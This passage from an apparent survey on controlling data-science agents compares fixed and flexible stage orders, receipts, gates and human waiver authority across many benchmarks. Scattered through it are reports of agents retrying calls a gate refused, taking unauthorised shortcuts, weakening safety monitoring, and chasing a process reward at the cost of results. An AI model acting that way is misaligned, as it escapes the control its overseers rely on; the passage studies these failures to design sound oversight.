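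Thirty-two runs are also too few to show that failures are rare. An agent that fails in 9% of runs has about a 5% chance of succeeding 32 times in a row, since 0.91³² ≈ 0.05. To rule out a failure rate above 0.5% with the same confidence, the lender would need about 600 consecutive successes, since 0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

A test with GPT 5.4 was less favourable to written plans. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) turned customer-service policies from τ²-bench into graphs of required steps. It compared an agent that had the graph in its prompt with one guided by an outside verifier. The verifier, also a language model, tracked the agent's progress through the graph and told it at each turn which requirement it had not yet met. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent got right in all four attempts.

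| Area | Policy only | Graph in the prompt | Graph tracked by verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.460 | 0.480 | 0.620 |
| Retail | 0.575 | 0.350 | 0.725 |
| Telecom | 0.250 | 0.325 | 0.675 |

The graph in the prompt helped a little in two areas and made the agent much less reliable in retail. Tracking helped most in telecom, where the policy requires long sequences of diagnosis, instruction and checking. These results support outside tracking more than strict enforcement, because the verifier was mostly advisory. It blocked an unauthorised change only once per user turn, so an agent that immediately tried again could get through. The benefit also varied between models. On the airline tasks, the verifier raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 0.480 to 0.680, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's only from 0.720 to 0.780.

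Kang and colleagues also checked whether agents in telecom reached the right result by following the required steps in order. Without the verifier, only 35.4% of the runs with a correct result met every procedural requirement. Over all 160 runs, the share with both a correct result and a correct procedure rose from 17.5% without the verifier to 56.2% with it. The outside advice helped a lot, but many runs still had a wrong result or an incomplete procedure.

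The evidence suggests that a strong model with a complete, precise plan will skip few steps, so a gate will seldom need to act. A gate that rarely acts does little harm as long as its statuses are correct. Its errors do more harm as models improve, because an agent that would have done the right thing now follows a wrong directive. Enforcement is therefore easiest to justify for strong models where receipts can show whether a step was done, without a language model's judgement.

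### Receipts and judgement in the loan example

The six stages differ in how much a receipt can prove.

| Stage | What a receipt can show | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Define the target | The agent saved a definition with a threshold, a period and a moment of prediction | Whether this is the kind of default that matters to the lender |
| Check the data | A script read every column, and the agent recorded a reason for keeping or dropping each one | Whether the lender knew each value when the borrower applied |
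| Split the data | The two sets have 19,000 and 1,000 loans and no loan in common | Whether to split at random or by date |
| Fit and compare models | Which models the agent fitted, on which loans, and how they scored on the validation set | Whether the agent tried a sensible range of models |
| Assess once on the test set | The lender's software ran the chosen model, and no other, on the test loans | Very little, if the split was suitable |
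| Report | The report exists, and its accuracy figure matches the assessment | Whether it describes the model's limits fully and fairly |

Software can enforce the split and the single assessment almost entirely from receipts because, as in the purchasing steps, a record of past actions is enough to determine whether the next one is allowed.

The data check is more like PM-Bench, because no receipt shows that the length of a loan was fixed when the borrower applied. If a language model judged whether it was, and blocked the agent whenever the model was uncertain, it could reject good columns just as the PM-Bench gate rejected correct choices. It would be safer to have the model flag doubtful columns for someone who knows how the lender compiled the table.

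Receipts must also be fresh, which was the purpose of the work-order numbers in the purchasing experiment. If the controller reopens the data check because of the loan-length column, the old list of usable columns is still on disk, and a gate that checks only whether the file exists would accept it again. To prevent this, the controller can issue a new number each time it opens a stage, and the program that runs the agent's code can stamp that number on the result.

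## What does a fixed order cost in quality and flexibility?

A controller can stop an agent from skipping a stage, but a fixed order may also make the work worse. The agent may deliver nothing if it can't follow the order, or it may follow the order and miss the chance to go back and correct a mistake. Because of the second risk, Zhou and colleagues ask for a harness that guides an agent's decisions without prescribing their sequence.

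Companies often accept these risks. In 16 of 20 case studies in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), developers defined the workflow's sequence in advance, mainly because this made the agents easier to control. One agent always looks up insurance coverage, then reviews whether a treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks, but it decides how to do each step.

Releasing one step at a time can lower capable models' accuracy by a few points, as the business procedures in the previous section showed. The best evidence on predictive modelling comes from GRACE-DS, a test environment by Tsymbalov and colleagues that compares fixed and flexible orders on the same tasks.

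### How GRACE-DS tests an agent

An agent in GRACE-DS begins every reply by naming one of eight states:

| State | What happens |
|---|---|
| PLAN | The agent states the measure of success, the validation method and the risks |
| EDA | The agent inspects the data without changing it |
| FEATURE_ENGINEERING | The agent defines how to prepare the columns |
| MODEL | The agent fits a model and registers it as a candidate |
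| VALIDATE | The software scores the candidate on the validation rows |
| CODE | The agent runs any other calculation |
| CODE_FIX | The agent repairs code that failed |
| FINAL_SUBMIT | The software scores one candidate on the test rows |

The software splits each table before the agent starts. The agent receives the training rows with their outcomes and the validation rows without them, and it never sees the test rows.

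While the agent works, hidden validators search its code for good practice, such as a check for missing values, and bad practice, such as using the outcome as an input column. The agent gets a hint about what is unresolved but never sees the exact test. If it did, it could pass by adding a line that counts missing values and then ignoring the result.

The agent must hand over a model that accepts raw rows. At the end, the software picks the candidate with the best validation score and replays it on raw data in a fresh environment. If a loan model relied on a column the agent had calculated by hand in its own copy of the table, it would fail this test, just as it would fail on a new applicant's data.

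The software then scores the replayed model once on the test rows and converts the result to a common scale:

quality = (score − trivial model's score) / (reference model's score − trivial model's score).

For example, if the trivial model has an AUC of 0.50 and the reference model 0.80, an AUC of 0.74 gives a quality of 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80.

### The fixed schedule lost runs

Tsymbalov and colleagues tested eight language models on ten tasks, including customer churn, house prices and diabetes. Each model attempted each task six times, with three different splits and two repeats, which makes 480 runs for every way of working, or regime. Five of the regimes matter most here:

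- Single shot: the agent writes one modelling program and cannot revise it.
- Unstructured: the agent can keep working and sees its errors and validation scores, but gets no named stages or hints.
- Restarts: the agent makes eight independent attempts from scratch, about as many model calls as the flexible regime uses, and the software keeps the best.
- Fixed stages: the software dictates planning, data inspection, feature engineering and modelling, in that order, followed by refinement.
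- Flexible stages: the agent chooses the next stage itself.

A run counts as completed if its model passes the replay and receives its single test score without a broken rule or a forced rescue. A run with no test score counts as zero in overall quality.

| Regime | Overall quality | Quality of scored runs | Completed runs | Runs with a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single shot | 0.536 | 0.604 | 88.8% | 4 |
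| Unstructured | 0.527 | 0.762 | 69.2% | 5 |
| Restarts | 0.686 | 0.716 | 95.8% | 34 |
| Fixed stages | 0.655 | 0.779 | 84.2% | 0 |
| Flexible stages | 0.754 | 0.779 | 96.9% | 1 |

The flexible regime beat the fixed one by 0.099 overall, yet the two had the same average quality on the runs that produced a score. Multiplying that average by the share of completed runs nearly reproduces the overall figures:

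- fixed: 0.779 × 0.842 ≈ 0.656
- flexible: 0.779 × 0.969 ≈ 0.755

Almost all of the difference therefore comes from runs that never delivered a valid model.

Two of the eight language models account for 55 of those 76 failures. On the fixed schedule, Qwen3-Next-80B, the only model that ran without reasoning, completed 23 of its 60 runs, and GPT-OSS-120B completed 42 of 60. GPT-5.4 completed all 60 of its runs under both regimes.

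Weaker models dropped out more often, so the surviving fixed runs come disproportionately from stronger models, which could hide a loss of quality. Comparing only GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash suggests that any hidden loss is small. Their overall quality was 0.761 with fixed stages and 0.777 with flexible ones. Dividing by their completion rates, 96.7% and 99.4%, gives about 0.79 and 0.78 per completed run. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the same division gives 0.67 and 0.76, so the fixed order may also have harmed the work that this model did finish, although the 0.67 is based on only 23 runs.

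With a capable model, the fixed order lowered overall quality by about 0.016. Models have improved since these tests, so the lender could expect a current one to follow a schedule at least as well.

The fixed schedule also made it harder for agents to recover from code errors. Code failed at some point in 235 fixed runs and 224 flexible ones, but 94.2% of those flexible runs still ended with a valid model, compared with 76.6% of the fixed ones. A controller should therefore let an agent repair its code whatever stage comes next on the schedule.

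### Order was not the only difference

The flexible regime also had rules. Its prompt included instructions to build a simple working model straight after planning, before looking closely at the data, and to name a second, different type of model to try later. The agent could not stop early until it had several validated candidates of at least two types. The fixed regime had neither these instructions nor the stopping rule, and its agents reached their first model only in the fourth stage.

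These rules could explain part of the gap in completed runs, because an agent that registers a working model early has something to submit if later work goes wrong. The agent was also limited to eight actions per run, so the three stages before the first model took up much of the fixed schedule. The experiment compares a rigid order with a recommended order plus a stopping rule, so it cannot separate the effect of relaxing the order from the effect of the stopping rule.

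The good result for flexible stages came from agents working within enforced limits. In both regimes, the software split the data, withheld the test rows, required a replayable model and allowed one final score. The flexible agent could choose when to inspect the data or fit a model, but it could not skip or repeat the final assessment. The unstructured agent, which had neither named stages nor hints, completed only 69.2% of its runs, fewer than on the fixed schedule.

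The experiment also did not test the start rule described earlier. The fixed regime in GRACE-DS is stricter because it prescribes the stage at every turn. A controller with only a start rule would probably lose fewer runs.

The advantage of revising work within a run also varied by task. Flexible stages beat restarts by 0.068 on average, but by 0.627 on one task about simulated nuclear fuel. Over the other nine tasks the average advantage was about 0.006, and restarts did better on six of them. On many ordinary tables, eight fresh attempts produce as good a model as one attempt with revisions.

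Restarts did carry a higher risk of critical errors, which in these runs were all forms of leakage. Either the agent used the outcome as an input or it fitted its final model to the training and validation rows together. (Roth's grammar allows the second practice before the final assessment, so not everybody would call it an error.) Tsymbalov and colleagues explain that independent attempts keep repeating the same faulty code because no feedback corrects it. The number of attempts matters as well. Four of the 480 single-shot runs had a critical error, a rate of 0.83%, and at that rate the chance of at least one in eight independent attempts is

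1 − 0.9917⁸ ≈ 6.5%,

close to the 7.1% that occurred. The fixed and flexible regimes avoided nearly all such errors, and the difference between none and one in 480 runs is too small to favour either. The validators look for patterns in the text of the code, so they may also have missed leakage that an agent wrote in an unusual way.

### Which stages deserve to be mandatory?

Tsymbalov and colleagues removed one state at a time and measured the change in overall quality and in the share of runs completed. The table shows the full results, some of which appeared in the first section, with changes in completed runs given in percentage points. The researchers did not test the flexible regime without planning.

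| State removed | Regime | Overall quality | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | fixed | −0.073 | −9.8 |
| Data inspection | fixed | −0.065 | −5.2 |
| Data inspection | flexible | −0.084 | −6.3 |
| Feature engineering | fixed | +0.004 | +3.3 |
| Feature engineering | flexible | −0.022 | +0.4 |

Of all the stages, data inspection has the strongest case for being mandatory. Without it, agents under every regime completed fewer runs and built worse models in the runs they did complete.

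The case for planning is weaker. Removing it hardly changed the quality of completed runs, but the number of runs that broke a rule rose from 65 to 96. The plan seems to have helped agents keep to the schedule, so an agent that has no trouble with that might not need one. A lender could reasonably encourage a plan without making a model's validity depend on it.

Feature engineering did not need its own stage because agents did that work while modelling. Requiring a separate stage would only have added another rule that agents could break.

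This kind of test has the same limitation as LW2S, however, because it measures a stage by what it adds to the score. Tsymbalov and colleagues never removed the split or the final assessment, and the assessment would look worthless by this measure. The measure probably also understates the value of data inspection, because the test rows come from the same table as the training rows and have the same faulty columns.

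GRACE-DS also supplies the target and does not require a report for the eventual user. It leaves the agent only two of the six stages in the loan example, the data check and the modelling, where letting the agent choose the order does the least harm to the validity of the result.

### Why chasing the process score did not help

GRACE-DS also gives the agent a reward for good process. Before any penalties, it is

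reward = 0.55 × performance + 0.15 × planning + 0.30 × code quality,

where each term lies between 0 and 1, and a critical error sets the reward to zero. If following good practice leads to good models, an agent that tries to maximise this reward should build better ones.

When Tsymbalov and colleagues told agents in the flexible regime to maximise the reward, the reward hardly changed and overall quality fell by 0.050. When they also disclosed the names of the criteria, the reward rose by 0.014 and quality fell by 0.039. They changed the prompt rather than training the model, so these results do not show what would happen if a developer trained a model on such a reward.

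One reason is that the agents had little room to improve their planning and code quality scores. In the ordinary flexible regime, they already earned 0.136 of a possible 0.15 for planning and 0.275 of a possible 0.30 for code quality, so perfect marks on both would have added only 0.039. The large remaining gain was in performance, but the instruction gave the agents no new way to improve it. Tsymbalov and colleagues conclude that the instruction drew the agents' attention away from modelling.

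The reward was also a poor guide to which regime worked best. The unstructured agent had the highest average reward, 0.647 against 0.600 for flexible stages, but the lowest overall quality. An agent can evidently earn reward for its steps and then fail to deliver a valid model. Within a single task, a higher reward tended to accompany a better model, with an average rank correlation of about 0.3, so the lender could use such a score to monitor progress but not to decide whether to accept the model.

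### Converting COBOL programs

GRACE-DS changed several things at once, but another experiment changed only what controlled the order of steps. In *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, Lwin and Kumar (2026) used language models to translate programs from COBOL, an old language that many banks still use, into Python. Both versions of the system used the same models, prompts, tools and source programs. In one, ordinary software fixed the order of applying, validating and testing code, and decided when to retry. In the other, the language model made these decisions.

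A run succeeded only if the translated program passed every test. The table also shows the average share of tests passed and, to show how bad the worst runs were, the fifth percentile of that share across repeated runs.

| Model | Control of the order | Successful runs | Tests passed, average | Tests passed, fifth percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | software | 90.2% | 96.6% | 95.9% |
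| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | language model | 91.8% | 96.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | software | 91.0% | 96.9% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | language model | 93.7% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Grok-Code-Fast-1 | software | 87.2% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
| Grok-Code-Fast-1 | language model | 90.6% | 95.8% | 94.1% |

Flexible control produced more perfect translations than the fixed order with all three models, by 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points, but passed slightly fewer tests on average because its failures were worse. If successful runs pass 100% of their tests, the averages imply that unsuccessful runs passed roughly 65% to 70% with the fixed order and 43% to 56% with flexible control.

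Lwin and Kumar also conclude that the fixed order made results less variable. This is clear only for Grok, whose fifth percentile was 1.0 point below its average with the fixed order and 1.7 points below with the flexible one. For the other two models, the gap was almost the same with both orders.

The differences in correctness are small. In a comparison of one final translation per program, translations made in the fixed order passed 9,006 tests and those made in the flexible order passed 8,986, a difference that deserves little weight. Oddly, both passed more tests than the original COBOL programs (8,886), although the aim was to reproduce the originals' behaviour.

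The two approaches differed much more in cost. Flexible control used up to 3.5 times as many tokens per successful translation as the fixed order. For programs that read and write files in sequence, each success cost over $140 with flexible control and about $40 with the fixed order, mostly because the model kept reasoning about what to do next and retried without a firm limit. In GRACE-DS, by contrast, the flexible regime used slightly fewer tokens than the fixed one, about 43,000 per run against 47,000. The software there capped the number of actions in both regimes, so flexible control need not be expensive if such a limit is set.

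The COBOL result applies best to the parts of modelling that a program can check, such as the split, the replay and the final assessment, and poorly to the data check, which is hard to test automatically. Lwin and Kumar expect a fixed order to help less where validation is weak, and think exploratory work may benefit from letting the model decide.

### Planning the whole job in advance

A fixed order of stages still lets the agent decide what to do within each one. *AGENTORCH* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a much stricter approach, in which the agent writes the entire workflow as a program before it sees any data. The program can contain branches and loops, but the language model is not involved once the program starts. The alternative is the usual agent loop, in which the model makes one tool call at a time.

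The researchers compared the two methods on 650 business procedures from the automation company Workato, each with several sets of inputs, for a total of 3,220 cases. The combined score covers both whether the agent followed the prescribed procedure and whether it made the right changes to the company's records.

| Model | Whole plan in advance | Step by step | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.1% | 50.8% | 40.7 |
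| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 51.8% | 66.9% | 15.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, with reasoning | 59.9% | 68.4% | 8.5 |

Working step by step was better for every model tested. Averaged over 31 models, its advantage grew from 26.3 points for procedures with one or two tool calls to 38.3 points for those with six or more.

As in GRACE-DS, much of the loss came from runs that produced nothing to score. Across the same 31 models, 70.7% of cases failed in this way when the agent planned in advance, compared with 0.5% when it worked step by step. Each failed case counts as zero. The average scores were 13.8% with advance planning and 46.4% step by step, and dividing each by its share of scoreable cases gives about 47% for both methods. This comparison makes advance planning look better than it is, because the plans that ran were more often for short procedures. For Claude Opus 5, whose plans failed in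 only 6.2% of cases, the same calculation leaves about half of the gap between the two methods.

Agents usually chose the right tools but got the details wrong, such as a tool's settings or a reference to an earlier result. Liu and colleagues let eight models revise their plans after seeing them run, which raised scores by 6.2 points on average. Of the 641 unusable plans that became usable, 84% had originally failed checks on such details, and software could have detected all of these faults before running anything. Three models that were shown only the errors from these advance checks achieved about three-quarters of the improvement.

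This is a reason to check a plan before using it, but not an argument against a fixed order of stages. The lender's plan puts the data check before the split. It does not specify which columns the agent will examine or what it will do with a suspicious one, and an agent could hardly write that down before opening the table. Liu and colleagues limit their conclusions to prescribed procedures that a company repeats on different inputs, and leave open-ended work to future research.

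The savings from planning in advance also depend on reusing the plan. Across 16 language models, working step by step took 15 to 35 times as many model calls and produced 1.4 to 5.3 times as much output, but each advance plan covered about five cases. A lender that builds a single model would use its plan only once. Claude Opus 5 wrote about 1,400 tokens for a complete plan and about 400 to handle one case step by step, so for a single job, planning in advance would have produced more output and a lower score.

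## Who may skip a required stage, and on what terms?

The finish rule lets a job close when every mandatory stage is done or waived, so somebody must have the authority to waive one. Suppose a loan analyst asks the agent to skip checking for missing values because she knows the lender's data warehouse already checks each loan record for them. A week later, with a deadline close, she asks it to skip the final assessment as well. Only the first request is reasonable, but a controller can't treat the two differently unless the lender has decided beforehand who may skip what.

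### Nobody, the agent, the user or a reviewer

The simplest rule, that nobody may skip anything, suits the stages that make the final score a sound estimate. But a required stage is sometimes redundant, and people who can't skip it tend to find a way round it. The analyst could satisfy the gate by having the agent write a script that reads every column and ignores what it finds. Agents also get round rules. *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) describes a system for programming agents that includes formal waivers because, in an early run, an agent broke a rule and explained why in prose that no gate read. Refusing a call doesn't always stop an agent either. When Zhang and colleagues ran their purchasing experiment with real tools, the gate refused calls from Qwen3.6-35B in 29 turns, and the agent tried again in 22 of them.

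Letting the agent decide saves people time, and the agent has often read more of the data than the user has, but agents are poor judges of their own authority. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models tasks with a permitted route and a tempting shortcut outside the agent's authority. In one task, the agent must draft a follow-up email and already has a contact record with enough information, but it can also search a manager's mailbox. The six models that completed at least 90% of the tasks took an unauthorised step in 43% to 61% of their runs, although no attacker was involved. They rarely needed to, because 86% of the tasks were completed in at least one run without an unauthorised step. Cao and colleagues designed the tasks to tempt the agent, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use. In October 2026, however, OpenAI disclosed that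 some of its own agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

The user has better grounds than the agent to decide whether to skip a stage. The analyst knows how the lender compiled the table and why it wants the model, and the agent can't learn either from the data. But she has a deadline, and if the agent asks for her approval every few minutes, she will probably start approving requests without reading them.

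An independent reviewer has no stake in the deadline, but the extra review causes delay, and a reviewer who must rule on every small exception will soon approve by habit too. The reviewer also needs authority to make the decision, which is different from permission to use the tool. In an insurance example from *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026), a junior underwriter approves a policy with an exposure of $8.2 million. The software allows it and the record shows a human review, but an exposure of that size needs a senior underwriter.

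None of these answers suits all six stages, so the lender could assign authority stage by stage:

| Stage | Who may waive it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Define the target | Nobody | Without a target there is nothing to predict |
| Check the data | The user, for parts that somebody has demonstrably done elsewhere | The user knows where the data came from |
| Split the data | Nobody | The final assessment would become impossible |
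| Fit and compare models | The user, who may accept a single model | The model may be worse, but its test score is still sound |
| Assess once on the test set | An independent reviewer | The lender would be using a model of unknown quality |
| Report | Nobody | The report has to disclose the waivers |

### What a waiver contains

Grabowski's waiver rules are the most detailed. Anyone, including an agent, may request a waiver and give a reason, but only a person can grant it, and each waiver has an owner and an expiry date. It must be one of four kinds: evidence that has to come from outside, a known gap, a postponed test, or a deliberate stand-in for something not yet built. While a waiver is open, the part of the program it covers cannot be marked "verified". Once it expires, the gate blocks until somebody renews the waiver or fixes the problem. Grabowski describes how the system works but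 does not measure whether people grant waivers wisely.

*IACDM* (2026), a method for AI-assisted programming, requires a written justification for every optional check the team skips. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) specifies a record for when a person changes an agent's output. The record includes the original, the changes, the reviewer, the rationale, the relevant policy and the time. It also shows whether the person only reworded the agent's decision or replaced it. A waiver record could similarly show whether an analyst accepted the agent's proposal to skip a check or overruled its advice to run it.

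For the loan example, a waiver needs to record:

- the stage, or the part of it, that the agent will not do
- the person who granted the waiver and the source of that person's authority
- the reason, with evidence where there is any
- the scope, meaning the exact data and job that it covers
- the time of the grant and the expiry date
- the consequences for later stages and for the report

The controller can check some of these conditions itself. Let A(m) be the set of people who may waive stage m. If person p grants a waiver for a table with fingerprint f, to expire at time e, the stage keeps the status "waived" at time t only while

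p ∈ A(m), t ≤ e and fingerprint(current table) = f.

If any condition fails, the stage goes back to "ready" and the agent has to do it or ask again to skip it. The controller must keep "waived" separate from "done". Both statuses satisfy the finish rule, but if the controller recorded a waived check as done, the agent would later write in its report that it had checked the data.

### Skipping the missing-values check

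The analyst's first request could lead to this waiver:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Skipped | Missing-values part of the data check; every other part remains mandatory |
| Status | Waived |
| Granted by | The loan analyst, who may waive checks already done in the warehouse |
| Reason | The warehouse program checks each record when it loads it; log attached |
| Scope | This job and this table of 20,000 loans, identified by its fingerprint |
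| Expiry | 30 days after the grant, or when the table changes |
| Later stages | The modelling code must stop if it meets an empty value |
| Report | "The agent did not check for missing values and relied on the warehouse's check" |

The agent still has to look for duplicates, impossible amounts and columns recorded after the outcome. The narrow scope matters because waiving the whole data check would also let the recovery payments through.

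Before she grants the waiver, the analyst should find out how the warehouse handles missing values. Suppose that 1,000 of the 20,000 borrowers gave no income and the program entered 0 for each. The table then has no empty cells, but if the other 19,000 borrowers earn 40,000 on average, the average in the table is 38,000, and the model treats the 1,000 as having no income. If the program deleted those loans instead, the model is trained without any borrowers who left the question blank. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a modelling workflow for genetic sequences, guards against this second problem with a checkpoint that does not pass if anyone has discarded rows without recording what they removed. The upstream log is therefore good evidence only if it shows both that the program looked for missing values and how it handled them.

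Counting blanks takes one line of code, so the controller could run the count even with a waiver. The agent would then skip only the slower work of finding out why values are missing, and the analyst would learn from a surprising count that her reason was wrong.

Suppose that a week later the lender adds 500 loans from a branch whose records bypass the warehouse. The fingerprint changes, so the waiver lapses. It should, because the analyst's reason doesn't cover the new loans. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* calls the failure to notice such a change stale-decision execution. In *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026), a change of facts or authority invalidates only the work that depends on what changed, and the old records stay in place. The definition of default still stands, but the agent must check the new loans and refit any model that will use them.

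### Skipping the final test

The analyst could justify skipping the missing-values check by pointing to work already done. But nobody could have assessed the chosen model beforehand, because it did not exist until the agent fitted it. Without that assessment, the lender would have only the model's validation score, which is probably too high.

The deadline is also a weak reason to skip this step. Running a finished model on 1,000 loans usually takes seconds, so the analyst would save almost no time. Someone who wants to skip such a quick step may fear the result, so the decision should belong to a reviewer who doesn't need the model to succeed.

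There can be a good reason to skip the test. If the agent has already used up the test loans, the reviewer could allow something like Grabowski's postponed test and have the lender assess the model on new loans later. But this would take two years, because default is defined as 90 days without payment in the first two years of a loan. If the lender has older loans that the agent has never seen, testing on those would be much faster.

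In the meantime, the waiver lets the job close but should restrict what the lender does with the model. The report must give no accuracy figure for new borrowers and must state that nobody has tested the model on untouched loans. The production system could block the model from deciding applications while the waiver is open, much as Grabowski's system withholds the status "verified".

### Does such an agent exist?

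There appears to be no published test of a data-science agent whose plan marks stages as mandatory and lets only the user skip them. The closest design is in Jaenecke's *Agent Architecture and Phase-Specific Prompts*, which describes an agent for forecasting how long purchased goods take to arrive. The agent follows a fixed sequence of stages, but the stage that calculates the target column runs only if the user has ticked a box in a questionnaire. Ordinary code reads the box, and the prompt states that the language model has no decision to make about it. The user's choice therefore takes effect without the model's judgement, as it should when a user skips a mandatory stage. But this stage is optional, and the user has no comparable way to skip a mandatory one.

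The same agent also shows how approval can become a formality. At the end of some stages, it asks the user any open questions, and a language model judges whether the reply is sufficient. The model is instructed to treat replies as sufficient by default. Even a bare "ok" is enough if there were no open questions or the user has answered them implicitly, for example by editing a file. This keeps the work moving, but a bare "ok" should never count as a waiver, because it includes no reason or scope.

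Commercial tools ask for permission to run pieces of code rather than to skip named stages. Genie Code, an agent from the data company Databricks, may ask the user to click Allow or Skip before it runs code, depending on an approval mode that the user can change. A user who skips a script may not realise that it contained the data check.

Zhang and colleagues measured a related mechanism in their purchasing experiment, where the user could cancel a step and the software would then block it. However, only one of the 63 calls that the gate blocked in the run with real tools was for a cancelled step. The other 62 repeated finished steps, so the experiment provides little evidence about skipping.

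### A bank-validation design without agent approval

At banks, independent reviewers who did not build a model validate it before use. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, proposes adding agents to this work without giving them authority over it. A basic workflow with no language model runs compulsory tests in a fixed order and leaves approval to people. The bank can then add an agent for one task at a time, such as reviewing the developers' documents, and the basic workflow still operates if the bank removes the agent.

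The agent may propose findings, requests for evidence and further tests, but it may not waive required work, decide how serious a fault is, approve a model or close a case. If it fails to save a result, the case stays pending. It must treat the documents that developers submit as evidence, not instructions, so a sentence in them such as "this test is not necessary" does not allow the agent to skip the test.

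Most of the enforcement is only a proposal. Ahmadi Achachlouei has built the compulsory tests and the checks that the test plan is complete, but not the software that would stop an agent from exceeding its permissions. The published results test the scoring method on five scripted policies, simple programs that imitate ways an agent might behave, and not on actual agents.

The test uses six versions of an artificial credit scorecard that contain five faults in total. The basic workflow reports three of the faults by itself, including a wrong weight that changes an applicant's result from rejected to accepted. Finding the other two faults requires somebody to notice what the tests do not cover. For example, a developer wrote that the predictions were acceptable, although one group of borrowers had 45 defaults when the model had predicted 20.

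| Scripted policy | Faults found (of 5) | Found beyond the workflow (of 2) | Other behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal answers | 5 | 2 | none |
| Repeats the workflow's findings | 3 | 0 | none |
| Escalates everything | 3 | 0 | 12 unnecessary actions |
| Flags harmless differences | 3 | 0 | 9 false alarms out of 14 |
| Believes the developers | 3 | 0 | accepts all 3 false statements |

A simple count of faults gives the four flawed policies the same score, but the workflow had already reported all three faults they found. Ahmadi Achachlouei then added to the basic workflow a test for the group with too many defaults. The policy that only repeats the workflow's findings rose from three faults to four, though its program had not changed. A bank that ignored this effect could mistake its own software's findings for the agent's skill, and might then give the agent more authority.

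Ahmadi Achachlouei also argues that watching agents obey their permissions cannot prove that the permissions hold. Software has to enforce them, and testers have to attack that software. Software can't prevent an agent from overlooking a fault. Showing that this is rare requires a long run of successes, and showing a rate below 1% requires 299 independent cases without a failure. The planned pilot has 12 families of cases, which is enough to test whether the procedure is workable but far too few to show that an agent is safe.

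*Agentic AI Systems Applied to Tasks in Financial Services* (Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan, 2025) describes an earlier design that relies on human judgement instead of fixed permissions. One crew of agents builds a model, with separate agents to extract the data, explore it, create new columns, and tune, train, evaluate and document the model. A second crew checks the documentation, rebuilds the model, examines its assumptions and tests it on extreme inputs. Each crew has a judge agent that reviews the other agents' work and advises a human expert, who assigns the tasks and steps in when an agent fails.

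Keeping a person in charge means no agent has the final say. But the same expert directs both the modelling crew and the crew that checks its work, so a lender would lose the independence that makes a reviewer useful. The design also doesn't specify which tasks the expert may skip or how to record a skip. One agent compares the documentation with a modelling guide, which could expose a missing stage, but an AI system wrote that guide for illustration. Ahmadi Achachlouei adds that Okpala and colleagues never compared the checking crew with a workflow of ordinary tests, so how much the crew contributes is unknown.

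### Can people exercise this control?

Authority to waive a stage is of little use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done. In *MUSE*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested how much the display of an agent's work matters. MUSE is a second agent that watches a data-science agent, sorts that agent's log into stages at five levels of detail and attaches warnings to suspicious steps. The user can ask about a step, have it verified or choose a repair.

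The study split 15 participants into three groups of five. One group saw the agent's raw log, one used MUSE, and one used DiLLS, an existing design that summarises the log. In this study, DiLLS showed the same kind of warnings as MUSE but gave users no tools to act on them. Participants had 30 minutes for each of two modelling tasks, such as predicting which customers would leave. A task succeeded if the finished program ran and the researchers found no mistake in its data preparation, choice of model, training or evaluation.

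| Condition | Successful tasks | Average time per task | Warnings fixed, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log | 5 of 10 | 26.2 minutes | no warnings shown |
| DiLLS | 9 of 10 | 18.6 minutes | 0.8 |
| MUSE | 9 of 10 | 17.0 minutes | 2.8 |

The large improvement came from having a readable summary with warnings, since MUSE added the ability to act but was not significantly faster than DiLLS and no more successful. If the averages are per participant, MUSE's five users fixed only 14 of their 36 warnings.

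More than half of all warnings were about unverified assumptions, such as what a column means, and another 16% were about missing data that the agent had not inspected. Users mostly acted on warnings with an obvious technical fix, such as those about relying on a single split, and seldom on those that required knowledge of the subject. This matters for waivers because a user may leave the most important part of the data check undone without deciding to skip it.

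Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their success. Average confidence was 5.80 in the MUSE group, and 4.20 and 2.60 in the other two conditions. If the last two figures follow the order of the conditions, people with the raw log were more confident than people with DiLLS, although they succeeded much less often. Three of the 15 participants largely trusted whatever the agent produced, and one of them was "very confident that AI can do everything right". Those three succeeded in five of their six tasks, so they had little reason to change their minds. Chen and colleagues warn that asking users more questions could shift responsibility to people who lack the knowledge to answer. A waiver request needs the information they suggest including in requests to users: why the agent proposes an action, which data it affects and what it would change later on.

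People can also stay involved by reviewing the work after each stage. Rodis (2026), in *Towards automated data analysis*, divides a risk analysis into four stages: describing the data and suggesting methods, writing code, running it, and interpreting the results. A person checks each result before starting the next stage in a new session, so that failed attempts don't influence later work. Rodis tried this with Gemini 3.0 Pro on data about electricity theft from more than 1.2 million Greek accounts. The supervisor asked for code that used the graphics processor, then for a version that needed less memory, and finally for a clearer report with a risk rating for every account. These corrections made the system usable, but they concerned speed, memory and format, and a single demonstration can't show whether such reviews also catch errors of method. The procedure also leaves the data-quality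 check to the supervisor's discretion, so a supervisor could skip it without giving a reason.

Errors of method are harder to see. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a published dataset of 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration. They used three modes: Chat, which cannot run scripts by itself; Code, which writes and runs programs on the user's computer; and Cowork, which has the most autonomy and may choose its own methods. In each mode, the agent had three tasks: propose research questions, write and carry out its own analysis plan, and carry out a plan the researchers had written. It did each task three times in each mode, for a total of 27 runs.

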